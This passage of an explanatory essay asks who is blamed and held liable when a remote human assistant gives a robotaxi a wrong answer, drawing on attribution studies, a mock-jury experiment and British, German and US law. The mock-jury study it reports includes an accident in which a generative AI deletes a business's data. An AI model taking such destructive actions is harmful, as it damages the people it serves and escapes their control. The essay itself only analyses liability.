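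Other findings count against a general tendency to blame the human. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied how 628 people judged cases where a human and a machine each acted independently. In the first two of three studies, participants blamed whichever one broke a rule, and the effect did not differ between humans and machines. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites earlier research in which people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control.

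The experiments therefore support a limited version of the crumple-zone prediction. A human who shares a mistake with a machine often gets more of the blame, but people readily blame a machine that is clearly at fault alone. None of these studies asked onlookers to judge a remote person who had answered a single question. *Intelligence brings responsibility* comes closest, but with the roles reversed. An AI assistant helped a human driver, and participants held both responsible. This gives some reason to expect that people would also blame a remote human adviser.

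### How responsible do remote workers feel?

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, put 274 people in a position much like a remote agent's. Each watched videos from an autonomous delivery drone in ten critical situations, and had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always displayed six actions, but support software left each participant six, four, two or one to choose from and greyed out any others. The researchers made every action in the last situation cause a crash, then asked participants how responsible they felt.

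Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of actions.

This suggests that the roadworks agent, who could choose "Yes" or "No" on the two-button screen, might feel fully responsible even though the picture gave little basis for choosing. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add "pseudo-choices" that keep people feeling responsible without giving them real influence. Their participants were not professional operators, and no real drone crashed. Participants also rated their own responsibility, so the study doesn't show whom the public would blame.

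### What the law does with the wrong answer

Legal systems can avoid some of these disputes by naming in advance who is responsible for a vehicle. The table compares how five sets of rules would probably treat the roadworks agent's mistake.

| Rules | Who answers | Effect of the agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain: Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised self-driving entity and a licensed operator | Could count against either or both |
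| Germany: Road Traffic Act | The vehicle's keeper, with separate duties for the manufacturer and a technical supervisor | The keeper is liable without fault; the supervisor may be liable if careless |
| Germany: remote-driving ordinance | The keeper and the remote driver | None, because the agent was not driving |
| California: noncompliance notices | The manufacturer | None; the notice goes to the same company |
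| US negligence and product liability | Anyone at fault, and the maker of a defective product | A jury may give the agent a share, which the employer usually pays |

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A vehicle can still meet this test if remote agents only answer its requests, but not if staff watch it so that they can stop it at once. The authorised self-driving entity must ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. On journeys where nobody on board could take over, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems.

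The operator would therefore have to explain the agent's training and the time limit, and the entity would have to explain why the ADS deferred to a doubtful answer. Both could have to explain the two-button prompt, since it connects the vehicle to the control room. Regulators can order either company to correct a failing, compensate the people affected or pay a penalty. The division of responsibility matters less when one company holds both roles. Much of the detail depends on regulations, and in 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

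The Act protects a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control, from prosecution for most offences arising from the way the vehicle drives itself. A remote agent is not in the vehicle, so this immunity does not cover them, and their protection depends on not counting as the driver.

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer compensate victims when an insured automated vehicle wholly or partly causes an accident while driving itself. The cyclist would not need to prove whether the agent or the software was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

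Germany's Road Traffic Act requires autonomous vehicles to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor must assess a proposed manoeuvre or deactivate the system when the vehicle signals the need. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition.

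That safeguard makes it harder for a manufacturer to blame a bad instruction entirely on the person who gave it. The safeguard fits the roadworks case imperfectly because the agent reported the colour of a light and did not specify a manoeuvre. A German court would have to decide whether "Yes" amounted to approving the car's plan to go.

In Germany, the keeper, usually the company that runs the vehicle, is liable to the cyclist without proof of fault. A technical supervisor can be liable under ordinary negligence rules, but the keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too. Germany's remote-driving ordinance, in force since December 2025, treats someone who steers a vehicle remotely as its driver. German law presumes that a driver who causes harm was at fault, so an employee who switches from advising a car to steering it takes on the burden of disproving fault.

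Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode. The manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV, which can consider it when regulating the company, but the notice itself is not a fine. The roadworks company would get the same notice whether the agent or the software was at fault. It might get none if a remote driver had been steering, because the car may then not have been in autonomous mode.

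Injured people in the United States mostly rely on negligence and product liability. Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused directly enough. The agent may have been careless, and so may the company if it set an unrealistic time limit. Under product liability, the cyclist could argue that the screen or the deference rule was a defective design and that a safer one was available. The company might reply that the agent's mistake was the real cause, but that defence is weak if the company should have expected such mistakes and designed for them.

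European product law is also becoming stricter. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the EU applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so claimants do not have to prove that the maker was negligent.

### How juries might divide the fault

An AI system cannot be a defendant, so jurors who blame one have to assign its share of the fault to another party. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as one in which the AI deleted a business's data, among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. They then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

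About 36% of the participants had assigned fault to the AI in at least one scenario. Their second answers varied considerably. Three people first assigned the same shares: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's share to the company. Another raised the other three shares roughly in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

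In 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with a larger share than if the company had absorbed all of the AI's fault. Some of this was scaling up, as the second juror did, but after allowing for that, there was still a shift to the victim or the user in 27% of cases. This suggests that the company will not always have to pay when people blame the AI. The user was a customer or member of the public, so the experiment doesn't show how much blame would move to a remote worker.

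### Outsourced and overseas staff

US employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work. They are less often liable for the mistakes of independent contractors, so liability can depend heavily on who employs the agent. Suppose the cyclist's losses are $100,000 and a jury assigns 10% of the fault to the cyclist, 40% to the robotaxi company, 30% to the agent and 20% to a software supplier. The table shows who would pay under some common American rules.

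| Situation | Robotaxi company | Outsourcing firm | Software supplier | Cyclist receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company employs the agent; each defendant pays its own share | $70,000 | – | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| Outsourcing firm employs the agent; each pays its own share | $40,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| Same, but the cyclist cannot collect from the outsourcing firm | $40,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
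| Same, but each defendant is liable for the full damages | Up to $90,000 | $0 | Up to $90,000 | $90,000 |

In the few states with a strict contributory negligence rule, the cyclist's 10% could mean receiving nothing at all.

Some states make a defendant liable for the full damages only above a certain share of fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the company. The court added the two, and the 64% total exceeded the state's 60% threshold. If the employee had worked for a separate contractor, and the court had not attributed the contractor's share to the company, the company would have stayed below the threshold.

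A robotaxi company that outsources remote assistance might still be liable if it closely controlled the agents' work, trained them badly or had a legal duty it could not hand to a contractor. Waymo's training and supervision of its agents in the Philippines are good for safety, but they would also help an injured person argue that Waymo controlled the work.

When the agent is overseas, the cyclist may struggle to sue the agent or the outsourcing firm, or to collect money from them. The firm may also keep evidence, such as shift records, where an American court cannot easily demand it. Prosecutors would face similar obstacles if they suspected an agent of a crime. British and German law reduce the problem by holding a licensed operator or an insured keeper responsible wherever the agent is. A US state could do something similar by making the robotaxi company responsible for every remote worker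 it uses, whoever employs them.

### If the company pays, does it matter who decided?

Who made the decision may hardly matter to the cyclist. If the company always has to pay, victims don't need to identify who acted or understand the software. The company can insure itself and spread the cost across its fares, the rationale Justice Traynor gave for strict product liability in a 1944 California case. The rule also gives the company, which has the best records, a financial reason to prevent the next accident.

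But a company can pay and still fix the wrong thing. The cheapest response to the roadworks crash would be to dismiss the agent, which would leave the glare, the two-button screen and the deference rule in place for the next one. Other companies would also learn nothing from a private settlement. Britain's 2024 Act deals with prevention separately, providing for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. People may speak more openly to such inspectors.

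Criminal courts need the facts because criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, whereas civil liability sometimes requires only a simple causal connection, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out. After the fatal Uber crash, prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Whether that was fair depends on details such as what she was looking at and what she knew about the disabled braking. A finding of company liability would not have required those details.

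Employers also discipline workers without going to court. Withdrawing an agent's certification after a mistake, as Waymo does, is a reasonable precaution during an investigation. But dismissing the roadworks agent would be hard to justify if most other agents would have given the same answer.

Finally, the companies may dispute which of them should pay. If the robotaxi company's contract requires the outsourcing firm to reimburse it for losses caused by careless answers, the firm will reply that the screen was unreadable and had no "Can't tell" button. The software supplier may say that the robotaxi company chose the deference rule against its advice. The companies' lawyers could still be asking for the image, the prompt and the ADS's reading of the light months after the cyclist has been paid.
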